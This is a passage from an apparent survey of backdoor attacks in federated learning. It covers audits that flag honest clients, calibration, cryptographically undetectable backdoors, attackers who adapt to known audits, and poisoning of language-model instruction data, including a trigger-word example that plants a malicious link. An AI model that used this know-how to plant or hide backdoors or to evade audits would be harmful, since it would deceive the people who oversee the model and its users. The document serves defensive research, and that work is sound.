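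Splitting the trigger also did little to help updates evade audits. On CIFAR-10, FLAME accepted 16.6% of the split-trigger updates and 21.8% of those with the complete trigger. On MNIST, it accepted 23.1% of the split-trigger updates and 19.6% of those with the complete trigger. Detection rates measured against DBA therefore don't necessarily show how well an audit detects unusually stealthy attacks.

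Splitting the trigger among clients affects what a trigger search can find. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece activated the backdoor at a median of 86% of the full trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. If an auditor searches one DBA client's model and recovers only that client's piece, that piece may well activate the backdoor in the global model by itself.

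All these experiments had 1 to 14 attackers among 100 clients. They explain why attack success rises so quickly when the share of backdoored clients is low, but none included a round in which most clients were backdoored.

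## Why do audits flag honest clients?

Some false alarms come from rules, such as FLAME's, that flag about the same number of clients whether or not there are attackers. Others occur because honest clients differ in their data and in how they train, and these differences can be larger than the ones a backdoor causes.

### Clients with different labels

The best-studied form of non-IID data is label skew, where clients have the classes in different proportions. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of kangaroos, which appear only in pictures from Australia or zoos, and emoji that only some groups of phone users type.

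They also explain how the labels affect an update. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a classifier's final scores is

$$p-y$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A training step moves the scores the opposite way, so it raises the classes that a client has many examples of and lowers the rest.

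Suppose a new model gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3, and three clients have ten pictures each. Client A has 8 cats, 1 dog and 1 ship. Client B has 1 cat, 1 dog and 8 ships. Client C has the same mix as A but adds a trigger to two of the cats and labels them as ships. Each client moves the last layer's biases, the constants added to the class scores, in the direction of its average $y-p$, where $y$ is the one-hot label and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities.

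| Client | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | +0.47 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| B, honest | −0.23 | −0.23 | +0.47 |
| C, backdoored | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The cosine distance is 0.08 between A and C, 1.11 between B and C, and 1.50 between A and B. An audit that compared only these directions would flag B, an honest client. The effect shrinks later in training, when the model's predictions are closer to the labels.

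To simulate label skew, researchers usually divide a standard dataset among imaginary clients. In a common version, they draw each client's class proportions $q_1,\dots,q_K$ from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} q_k^{\alpha-1}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how similar the clients' data is. With ten classes, each class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points at $\alpha=0.1$, 12 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 3 at $\alpha=10$. When $\alpha$ is small, most clients therefore have data mainly from a few classes.

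BoBa tries to remove label skew from the comparison by working out each client's labels first.

1. For each class, the server adds up the client's changes to the last layer's weights. A large positive sum suggests that the client has many examples of the class.
2. The server forms one group per class from clients that have enough examples of it. The groups overlap, and each client joins about the same number of them.
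3. Within each group, the server gives a vote to each client's nearest neighbours.
4. The server weights each client in the average in proportion to $e^{K}$, where $K$ is the client's number of votes, and adds a small contribution from earlier rounds.

With 5 malicious clients among 50, the attack success rate was at most 0.9% for four attacks on three image datasets. Wang and colleagues measured attack success and accuracy but not false positives. An honest client can lose nearly all its influence without being flagged, because a client with three fewer votes than another gets about a twentieth of the other's weight. The server also discards a client's update if the client's trust score was below the median in the previous round, and about half of that round's clients fall below the median even if all are honest.

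### Same labels, different pictures

Inferring the labels does not help if clients have the same classes but their pictures look different. Tan, Li and colleagues call this domain skew in *DoBlock*. They gave clients digits from four collections, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Some clients tried to plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The table shows the accuracy on two of the collections and the average attack success rate over all four.

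| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, SVHN | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.8% | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| FLAME | 78.6% | 83.7% | 95.9% |
| AlignIns | 90.5% | 34.8% | 62.3% |
| MASA | 79.9% | 49.7% | 34.9% |
| DoBlock | 98.2% | 92.6% | 0.7% |

The three audits reduced accuracy and still let much of the backdoor through. Tan and colleagues argue that the audits mistake honest updates for outliers, while poisoned updates blend in with the varied honest ones. They don't report how many honest clients each audit flagged, so excluding honest clients may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Other steps could also contribute, such as AlignIns shrinking long updates and FLAME adding noise.

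DoBlock avoids the problem by not auditing clients. Each client keeps its own classifier and shares only a small module that adapts the style of the images. This is a different kind of system, because the clients no longer train a common classifier.

### The same honest clients in round after round

FedMAST, the audit in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, combines seven kinds of evidence about each client. Most of them use 22 features of the client's update, such as its size and direction, how the change is spread over the layers, and how concentrated its singular values are.

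- **Round:** how far the features lie from the round's median.
- **Pairs:** whether two related features are jointly unusual, since an attacker who hides one may distort the other.
- **History:** how far the features, measured relative to the round, depart from those of previously accepted updates.
- **Anchor:** how far the raw features lie from the centre of that history.
- **Trajectory:** how a client's features change over its appearances.
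- **Momentum:** how suspicious the client looked in earlier rounds.
- **Spectral drift:** a running average of changes in the singular values, which keeps their direction.

The server normally flags a client if at least two of the first three scores exceed their thresholds, or if the spectral drift alone does. The other scores help rank clients and check the group the server has accepted.

In the main tests, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round, and the clients trained on CIFAR-10 images. The share of honest clients that FedMAST flagged ranged from 4.2% against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) to 23.8% against LGA, an attack that aligns each layer of the poisoned update with honest updates. AlignIns flagged 52% to 65% of honest clients in the three attacks where both audits ran, and FLAME flagged 18% to 26%.

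False positives were spread unevenly across honest clients. In an LGA test with $\alpha=0.3$, five honest clients made up 8.27% of honest appearances but 28.26% of false positives. FedMAST rejected them 82.98% of the time, compared with 19.00% for the other honest clients. Label imbalance does not explain the difference, because the most common class made up 43.3% of these five clients' data, compared with 45.9% for clients overall.

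One possible cause is the threshold for spectral drift. The server sets it at the 85th percentile of scores among clients it has seen at least five times, unless a fixed minimum is higher. Up to 15% of these clients can therefore be above the threshold even if all are honest. Since the score is a running average, the same clients tend to stay above it. Spectral drift was also the most useful evidence against LGA, detecting 89% of the poisoned updates, while none of the first three scores detected more than 2%.

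Differences in training may also cause audits to flag honest clients. The honest clients used learning rates between 0.003 and 0.005 and made one to three passes over their data, so the product of learning rate and passes could differ by up to a factor of five between two of them.

### A changed training recipe

A change in the learning rate alone can make a clean model look suspicious. Khilar, whose method reads the trigger from the weights, tested it on six clean models. Some were trained at a different learning rate from the models used to set the threshold. The method flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold.

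Audits probably flag honest clients because subtracting a clean model's weights cancels the ordinary changes only if both models were trained the same way. If ordinary training moves a weight by 4 and slow training moves it by 1, subtracting the ordinary change from the slow one leaves −3, even though neither model has a backdoor.

To fix this, Khilar rescales each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. In the example, this multiplies the slow model's change by 4 and leaves a difference of zero. With rescaling, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the test. However, a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none in a sample of six about 5% of the time.

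Clients' training can differ even when the server gives them all the same learning rate and number of passes, because a client with 5,000 examples takes ten times as many steps per pass as one with 500. Rescaling the updates can correct for the resulting difference in size, but it also hides the large updates used in model replacement, so the auditor needs to check update size separately.

### Giving suspects a second hearing

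Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to clear honest clients after a first round of suspicion.

1. The server finds the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most, clusters the clients by those layers, and trusts the largest cluster.
2. It scores every client by how well its weights in a fixed set of layers line up with the average update, and averages the score over rounds. It uses these scores to move unusual clients out of the trusted group and to return some suspects to it.
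3. For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and includes the result in the average at a weight of 0.3. Returned suspects get a weight of 0.7.

An honest client that FedSurrogate flags therefore keeps some influence. With 4 attackers among 20 clients and $\alpha=0.5$, the false positive rate ranged from 1.1% to 9.1% across four image datasets and three attacks. The table gives the detection and false positive rates on CIFAR-10 for two of the attacks.

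| Audit | Fixed patch | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% / 9.1% | 99.0% / 8.3% |
| FLAME | 99.8% / 31.9% | 100% / 31.9% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% / 40.3% | 30.5% / 41.9% |
| Snowball | 100% / 87.6% | 100% / 87.6% |
| FedGrad | 100% / 71.5% | 1.0% / 98.0% |

FedGrad, which looks for anomalies in the last layer, rejected nearly every honest client under Neurotoxin and accepted nearly every attacker. On CIFAR-100, it rejected all the honest clients. Snowball's rejection rate amounts to 14 of the 16 honest clients, which leaves only two clients in the average. Snowball's and FLAME's rates each barely changed across the four datasets, from simple digits to CIFAR-100, so they probably reflect how many clients each rule keeps rather than how the clients' data differ.

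In FedSurrogate's second step, the cutoff for returning suspects is never above their median score, so the server returns at most about half of them. This suits a round in which the suspects are 4 attackers and 5 honest clients. But with 9 attackers among 20 clients, all the suspects could be attackers, and the server could still return several. The attack success rate was below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but it reached 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

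The published description also leaves unclear whether honest clients should score high or low. Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients score high, but their rule returns the suspects with low scores.

### Setting a threshold without clean models

An auditor who has clean models can raise the threshold until the audit flags few enough of them. Without clean models, the auditor sees only how many clients the audit flags. If it flags 10% of clients, those could all be backdoored or all be honest.

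The server can instead set the threshold from the scores in that round. FedMAST does this for its first two scores, using the median plus three times the scaled MAD. If a score followed a normal distribution, about 0.1% of honest clients would score above this threshold. FedMAST's actual false positive rates were far higher, partly because the server also uses other rules, and partly because real scores may not be normal and a round of ten clients gives only a rough estimate of the spread.

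The auditor can instead use earlier rounds as a reference. FedMAST's main experiments started with a fixed history of 50 rounds without attacks, so the auditor had a clean reference.

A third possibility is for the auditor to train some clean models and, as Khilar does, use the highest score among $m$ held-out ones as the threshold. If a new clean model comes from the same distribution, each of the $m+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is then

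$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

The auditor needs 19 clean models for a false positive rate of 5% and 99 for a rate of 1%. With a single clean model, the rate is 50%. Khilar's threshold for the Qwen models is based on one clean model, so the absence of false alarms there is weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

A published false positive rate may not transfer to a new system, because the formula holds only if the clients' clean models come from the same distribution as the models used to set the threshold. A different label mix, image style or learning rate breaks this condition, and using more calibration models does not fix it.

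Published thresholds may also depend on knowledge that an auditor lacks. Abacha and colleagues tested five values for a limit on FedSurrogate's cutoff in a CIFAR-10 experiment where they knew which clients were attackers. The false positive rate was 24.7% at the lowest value and 3.7% at the value they chose. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the rate was between 5.2% and 9.1%, and it rose to 16.4% against an attack that poisons only the layers most important for the backdoor.

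### Tests that leak information

Choosing a threshold with the attackers known is one way in which a test can flatter an audit. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, examine several others. Their clients train a model to detect intrusions in network traffic, and the server judges each client with the help of a small clean dataset. They removed four common flaws from the tests:

- Researchers standardise the data with averages that include the test data.
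- The server's clean dataset comes from the same pool as the clients' data.
- The result rests on a single random seed.
- The filter knows the attacker's trigger.

Overlap between the server's and the clients' data matters most when measuring false alarms. It makes honest clients look more like the server's reference than they would in practice, so a test with this overlap can underestimate the false positive rate.

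In one experiment, the backdoor's attack success rate fell from 49% to 12% when the server knew the trigger. RepGuard, the new defence by Tusar and Sazid, seemed to have a large and significant advantage over FLTrust on one dataset when tested with three random seeds, but the difference was no longer significant with six.

They also rebuilt another defence, P4P, from its published description. Their version classified traffic no better than plain averaging and did not stop the backdoor. They suspect it excluded honest clients with skewed data because the description left out some settings, and they don't blame the original method.

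RepGuard excludes honest clients by design. It keeps the $N-2f$ highest-scoring clients, where $N$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the largest number of attackers the server expects. With ten clients and two attackers, it keeps six and drops four. Even if it drops both attackers, it also drops two of the eight honest clients, or 25%.

### What a client with rare data loses

Excluding honest clients lowers accuracy only slightly if the remaining clients have similar data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Abacha and colleagues, Snowball's mean accuracy was 87.1% when all clients had the same mix of classes, compared with 92.2% for plain averaging. When the mixes differed, plain averaging still reached 90.1%, but Snowball fell to 54.9% because the data of the few clients it kept could not replace the data of those it excluded.

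Overall accuracy can hide a loss that affects only a few clients. In FedMAST's LGA test, overall accuracy fell only from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the last round, although the server rejected five honest clients most of the time. Many other clients had pictures of the same ten classes. Suppose instead that one hospital has nearly all the examples of a rare disease that makes up 0.5% of the test cases. If the model's accuracy on that disease fell from 90% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.45 percentage points.

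Repeated exclusion also leaves such a client few chances to contribute. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, it picks each client about 20 times. A client rejected 83% of the time gets about 3 updates into the global model, compared with 16 for a client rejected 19% of the time. Between those rounds, the other clients' training can overwrite what the model learned about the disease.

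Excluding the hospital's update can make the next one more likely to be flagged, because a model that has learned little from the hospital's data still makes large errors on them, which is likely to make the next update look unusual too. When FedMAST builds its history during training, it adds only accepted updates with suspicion scores at or below the round's median, so an unusual honest client has little influence on what the audit later treats as normal. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* suggests calibrating the audit separately for each client. That could help the hospital, but if a client was backdoored from the start, the auditor would calibrate on backdoored updates and treat them as normal.

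## What can an audit not rule out?

A better audit might catch some backdoored clients that published audits miss. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, no audit can find every backdoor in a realistic time, even if the auditor reads all the weights. The proofs rely on the same kind of assumption as the security of modern encryption.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

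*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest trainer with a dishonest one. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell such classifiers from honestly trained ones.

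If the auditor can only run the model, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce an input with a valid signature, so no efficient search will find one. An auditor who reads the weights might notice the added check.

The proofs for an auditor with full access cover networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. In one of these networks, hidden unit $i$ computes

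$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $g_i$ is a list of random weights and $b_i$ is a random shift. The attacker draws the weights so that, for a secret vector $k$, every product $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then moves each cosine by half a period and reverses its sign. For example, a unit with the value $\cos(2\pi\times0.1)=0.81$ changes to $\cos(2\pi\times0.6)=-0.81$. The classifier's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these values, so it reverses too.

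Anyone who knows $k$ can confirm the backdoor immediately. Without $k$, distinguishing these weights from ordinary random numbers is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attacker trains honestly except for tampering with the random numbers. The proof holds even if the auditor has the training data. Combining several efficient audits doesn't help, because the combination is itself an efficient audit.

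#### Later extensions

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a class of deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing time. The extension applies only when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

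In this class, the weights of backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The audit flagging a model is one such event, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05 and an audit flags 5% of honest models, it catches at most 10% of backdoored ones.

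The distributions can be this close because honestly trained models have the same weakness. The secret key in this construction is a large change to the input that barely affects the network's output. Every network of this class has such changes, but finding one without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker knows one because of how they chose the random weights. Unlike an ordinary trigger, this kind of backdoor doesn't force an output of the attacker's choice.

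Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work better than those the key provides. They describe a further extension to some language models that uses obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program while preserving what it does. It is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled programs. Khilar cites work by Choudhary and colleagues that extends undetectability against efficient auditors to pretrained image classifiers.

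### Can a backdoor learned from data stay hidden?

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't get this protection with false labels alone. The argument is about the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers.

1. The attacker labels some number of examples according to the rule and trains a model on them with a publicly known procedure.
2. If the attack works, the model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. The training has therefore learned the rule from those examples.
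3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

A model can't acquire a rule from false labels if the rule is too hard to learn, whether or not part of the rule is kept secret.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 after reduction modulo 1,024. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction recognised new triggers after training with 10,000 triggers.

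| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the hard rule was useless to the attacker too. The models had memorised many of their training examples, with 82% to 87% accuracy on the training set, but had not learned the rule. With a published backdoor triggered by writing style, the attacker's accuracy was 79% and the defender's was 80%.

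The defender in the main argument has labelled examples of triggers, but an auditor in federated learning has none, because they are in the client's private data. The auditor can run the client's model on any input, but must first find inputs that contain the trigger. If one ordinary text in a million contains it, the auditor would need to try about a million random texts, on average, to find one.

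In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger search to propose inputs and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as using the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings. When the trigger required ten strings together, most reconstructions still had an error above 5% after 10,000 examples. The search was also given the backdoor's target output, which an auditor may not know.

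The argument also covers only reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a model has one. Khilar notes that, conversely, if detection is impossible, recovery must be too, because an auditor who recovers a possible trigger can test it and so detect the backdoor.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) links a learning problem's vulnerability to backdoor attacks with its memorisation capacity, and identifies settings in which no such attack through poisoned data can succeed. To rely on this result, an auditor would have to show that the clients' task is one of these settings, which would probably be hard for a large neural network.

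### Which case fits a client?

The answer depends on how the trigger rule gets into the client's model.

| Route into the model | Who could use it | Does Kaneko's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| False labels in the training data | The client's owner, or anyone who supplies its data | Yes |
| Training inputs tailored to a secret key | The client's owner, or anyone who supplies its data | No |
| Random numbers used in training | Whoever chooses them, including the starting weights | No |
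| Weights written directly | The client's owner, or the server | No |

An honest client that trains on mislabelled data fits the first row. A malicious client can submit any weights, so the auditor can't assume that the client's backdoor is learnable.

The impossibility proofs don't apply to every malicious client. Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. compare a dishonest trainer with an honest one who draws fresh random weights, but in a federated round, honest clients start from the global model. If that model's first layer were random and fixed, honest clients' updates to it would be zero, and a client that replaced the layer would be easy to spot.

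For their own setting, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which the party checking the model supplies the random numbers and the trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure. Such a proof would show that a client had trained correctly on its data, but it would not help against poisoned data, because the server still couldn't tell whether the labels were false.

Averaging and further training also hinder the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, but leave open whether their backdoors for random-weight networks can. None of these proofs covers an ordinary client that updates a shared model over many rounds, and there is also no proof that such a client's backdoor must be detectable.

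The party that supplies the starting weights, which could be the server or the publisher of a language model for which the clients train adapters, is in a better position to use these constructions. Every client would start with the same hidden weakness, so comparing the clients' weights with one another or with the starting weights would not reveal it.

### How much must a backdoor change?

Even without cryptography, a backdoor can leave too little evidence. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, derive a limit for an ideal auditor who sees the training data and knows exactly what clean and poisoned examples look like. With $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false positive rate, the limit is

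$$D-F\le \gamma N\cdot \text{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

$N$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is the fraction that are poisoned, so $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned examples. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean examples ($P_0$) and poisoned examples ($P_b$). An audit's advantage over random flagging is at most the expected number of poisoned examples times this distance.

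Suppose a client has 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, and the distance is 0.01. Then $D-F$ is at most 0.1, so an audit that flags 5% of clean clients catches at most 15% of backdoored ones. An auditor who sees only the trained model can't do better, because the model contains no information about the poisoning that isn't in the data.

The limit has no effect on most of the attacks in published tests. A picture of a car with an added patch and the label "bird" almost never occurs in clean data, so the distance is close to 1 and the right-hand side is about 10. Since $D-F$ can't exceed 1 anyway, the formula then allows perfect detection but doesn't guarantee it, and a real auditor lacks both the data and the knowledge of the attack.

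Not knowing the attack limits an auditor even when the data are available. Pichler and colleagues consider an auditor who sees the training data and knows the clean distribution but not the poisoned one. To keep the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate at 10% for every possible backdoor and clean distribution, the auditor would need at least $10^{942}$ training examples for images the size of MNIST digits and at least $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10 images. This holds even if the poisoned examples differ almost completely from the clean ones.

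These numbers describe the worst case over all possible data, including data that look nothing like photographs. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in particular settings. They conclude that an auditor has to make assumptions about the data or the attack, because no audit works in every setting.

#### Checking an input instead of a model

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The paper uses this task because undetectable backdoors make it impossible to judge some models without a particular input.

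The defender's best possible confidence falls as the backdoored model differs from the original on more inputs, and as the class of possible models gets more complex. Rare deviations therefore help the defender, who can learn the normal behaviour from random examples and compare it with the model's answer on the suspicious input. Under the limit derived by Pichler and colleagues, however, more poisoned examples help the auditor. Khilar says both results show that detectability scales with how often a model deviates, but the effects are opposite because the tasks differ.

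The defence also requires the trigger to be a random input that the attacker doesn't choose. An efficient version works for any efficiently learnable class of models, but Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient version works for polynomial-size circuits in general, because an attacker can obfuscate them. This kind of check happens after the global model is in use, so it can't replace an audit of the clients.

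### Attackers who know the audit

Audits often become much less effective when an attacker knows what they measure, as MARS and Coward did in their designers' own tests. Khilar recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, but in none of the eight models whose attacker knew the statistic being measured. In those eight, the attack success rate was still 100%, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. These results measure trigger recovery, not detection, and the eight models covered only two triggers.

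Evading an audit sometimes weakens the backdoor. The backdoors that Fu and colleagues built to evade FreeEagle, for example, hardly worked. A useful test therefore measures both how often the audit misses the backdoor and how well the backdoor still works.

If an audit is tested without an attacker who knows how it works, the measured detection rate is only an upper bound on the rate against such an attacker. That attacker can use any attack from the test or look for a better one, so the audit can't catch them more often than it caught the hardest-to-detect attack in the test. Adding a knowledgeable attacker to the test makes the bound more realistic, but it is still an upper bound because the researchers may not have found the best attack. Pichler and colleagues recommend finalizing the audit first and then letting the attacker adapt to it.

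The false positive rate of a single-model audit with a fixed threshold doesn't change with the attacker's knowledge, because the clean clients' models stay the same. It can change in a comparison audit. For example, attackers who knew how MARS works caused it to flag nearly all the clean clients. Because nobody has adapted accidental backdoors to the audit, the upper bound may also be a fair estimate for clients that have them, provided that their data and training resemble those in the test.

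### What does "not flagged" mean?

If $s$ is the share of backdoored clients, the chance that a client is backdoored after it passes the audit is

$$\frac{s(1-D)}{s(1-D)+(1-s)(1-F)}$$

The table assumes that 10% of clients are backdoored and that the audit flags 5% of clean ones.

| Detection rate for the backdoor in question | Chance that a client that passes is backdoored |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
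| 50% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row, the audit flags backdoored and clean clients equally often, as it would if the backdoor were undetectable. A client that passes is therefore just as likely to be backdoored as it was before the audit.

The auditor usually knows neither the share nor which row applies, so they can't justify calling an unflagged client clean or giving a probability that it is. They can say that, at the chosen threshold, the model showed no sign of the kinds of backdoor that the audit detects in tests. They should also name those backdoors, give the measured detection and false positive rates, and mention whether any attacker in the tests knew how the audit worked.

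## How do all clients come to be poisoned, and what can be done when all are flagged?

If an audit flags every client in a round and the server excludes them all, the server has nothing to average. The right response depends on how the backdoors got into the clients' models and whether the flags are correct.

### Three causes

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how one attacker can control many clients, either by taking over genuine ones or by injecting fake ones. A round in which every client is backdoored is rare unless the attacker controls much of the population. If the server picks ten clients at random from a large population, all ten are backdoored in about 35% of rounds when the attacker controls 90% of clients, in 0.1% of rounds when it controls half, and in one round in ten million when it controls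 20%.

The starting model may already carry a backdoor from its publisher or from an earlier round, and every client then receives it. Excluding clients doesn't help in this case, so the server has to return to an earlier global model without the backdoor or start from a different public model.

Honest clients may also train on contaminated data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies this in federated instruction tuning, where clients train LoRA adapters on questions and answers to make a language model follow instructions. Organisations often take such data from public collections of chatbot conversations, from crowd workers or from their own users. An attacker who puts poisoned examples in these sources can reach many clients without controlling any of them. Zhao and colleagues cite research that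 puts the cost at no more than $100.

### Honest clients with contaminated data

Zhao and colleagues' conversation with ChatGPT shows how a poisoned example can arise. They told it to invite the user to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a word such as "Firstly". When they asked, "Firstly, how much does the sun weigh?", it gave the sun's mass followed by the link. If a company later trains on its users' conversations, this question and answer become a poisoned example with an ordinary word as the trigger. Other poisoned examples in the study used rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers.

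In the main experiments, ten clients, all with some poisoned examples, trained adapters for Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B over 100 rounds. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded between 92.8% and 99.5% of the time. The success rate exceeded 70% with only 2% poisoned and levelled off near 95% once 6% were poisoned, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. Zhao and colleagues more cautiously report a success rate above 85% with just under 10% of the data poisoned.

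They also varied the number of affected clients, poisoning 10% of the data on each. The attack success rate was below 1% with one affected client out of ten and above 60% with four. With four, 4% of all the data was poisoned, yet poisoning just 2%, spread over all ten clients, gave a rate above 70%. Spreading the poison thinly over many clients therefore seems to help the attacker.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL all failed once most clients were affected. FoundationFL adds artificial updates to the clients' updates and then applies a robust rule such as the median. When fewer than half of the clients were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero, but FoundationFL did not. The researchers call existing defences fundamentally ineffective against contaminated data. For Krum and FreqFed, their results support this only when most clients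 are affected, which is also when comparison audits usually fail. The researchers did not test any single-model audits.

#### A signal-to-noise ratio for backdoors

Zhao and colleagues explain these results by comparing the backdoor to a weak signal that many clients send at once. Each affected client's update contains a small push in roughly the same direction, so the pushes add up in the average. They measure this combined effect with the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR).

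1. Average the updates of the affected clients, $\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}$, and those of the clean clients, $\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Take the difference between the two averages and scale it to length 1. This is the estimated backdoor direction $\hat v$.
3. Split the global model's update $\Delta$ into a part along $\hat v$ and a remainder, and compare their squared lengths:

$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\|(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\|^2}{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\|^2}$$

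Suppose a model has two weights. The clean clients' average update is (1, 0) and the affected clients' is (1, 0.5), so the backdoor direction is (0, 1). If half the clients are affected, the global update is (1, 0.25) and the BSNR is $0.25^2/1^2$, or about 0.06. If 80% are affected, the global update is (1, 0.4) and the BSNR is 0.16.

In the experiments, the highest BSNR during training rose until about half the clients were affected and then fell. With few clean clients left, the clean average and the estimated direction become unreliable. Zhao and colleagues don't believe that the backdoor had weakened. In the example above, where both averages are exact, the ratio keeps growing. If every client is affected, there is no clean average and the BSNR is undefined. Calculating the BSNR requires knowing which clients are affected, so an auditor couldn't use it to find them.

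The BSNR also changes during training. It rises quickly in the early rounds, peaks and then declines, because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on the poisoned examples and so learns little more from them. The affected clients' updates then resemble clean ones. An audit of updates is therefore most likely to find the backdoor early in training, and the peak comes earlier when more clients are affected. An audit of the full models could still find the backdoor later.

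### Cleaning the data

Most of an affected client's data may be clean, so excluding the client wastes it. *ProtegoFed* presents a method that removes poisoned examples instead of clients. The method compares training examples with one another, and most examples can be clean even when every client has some poisoned ones.

It relies on a difference in how models learn. A backdoor links many different inputs to one output, and models learn such a simple link faster than they learn an ordinary task. This affects the gradient of a poisoned example, which is the list of weight changes that the example calls for. The difference is easier to see after a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. For a gradient $g$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, the transform is

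$$\hat g=C_M\,g\,C_N^{\top}$$

where the matrices $C_M$ and $C_N$ contain cosine waves of increasing frequency. The clients and the server carry out the method once, before the first round.

1. Each client calculates the gradient of every example for one small adapter matrix in the model's last layer, and transforms it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this gives 16,384 numbers per example.
2. The client reduces these to two numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that keeps similar items close together, and clusters the examples. It tries two clustering algorithms and uses the one that separates the groups better. If neither separates them well, it treats all its examples as clean.
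3. The client sends the server the centre of its largest cluster, calculated from the full 16,384 numbers.
4. The server clusters the centres it receives, averages those in the largest cluster and sends this global centre to every client.
5. Each client adds the global centre to its own examples, clusters them again and trains only on the examples that fall into the same cluster as the global centre.

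The clients need the server's help because each has too few examples to cluster reliably. When ten clients separately ran GraCeFul, a similar method designed for a single large dataset, they found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples.

The main tests had 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned, and covered four question-answering datasets and four attacks. ProtegoFed detected between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. In the combination with the lowest detection rate, about a quarter of the removed examples were clean, according to the published scores. That is about 3% of the clean data. When none of the data were poisoned, the method lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. It added about 13 seconds, or 1% of the training time.

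#### When cleaning fails

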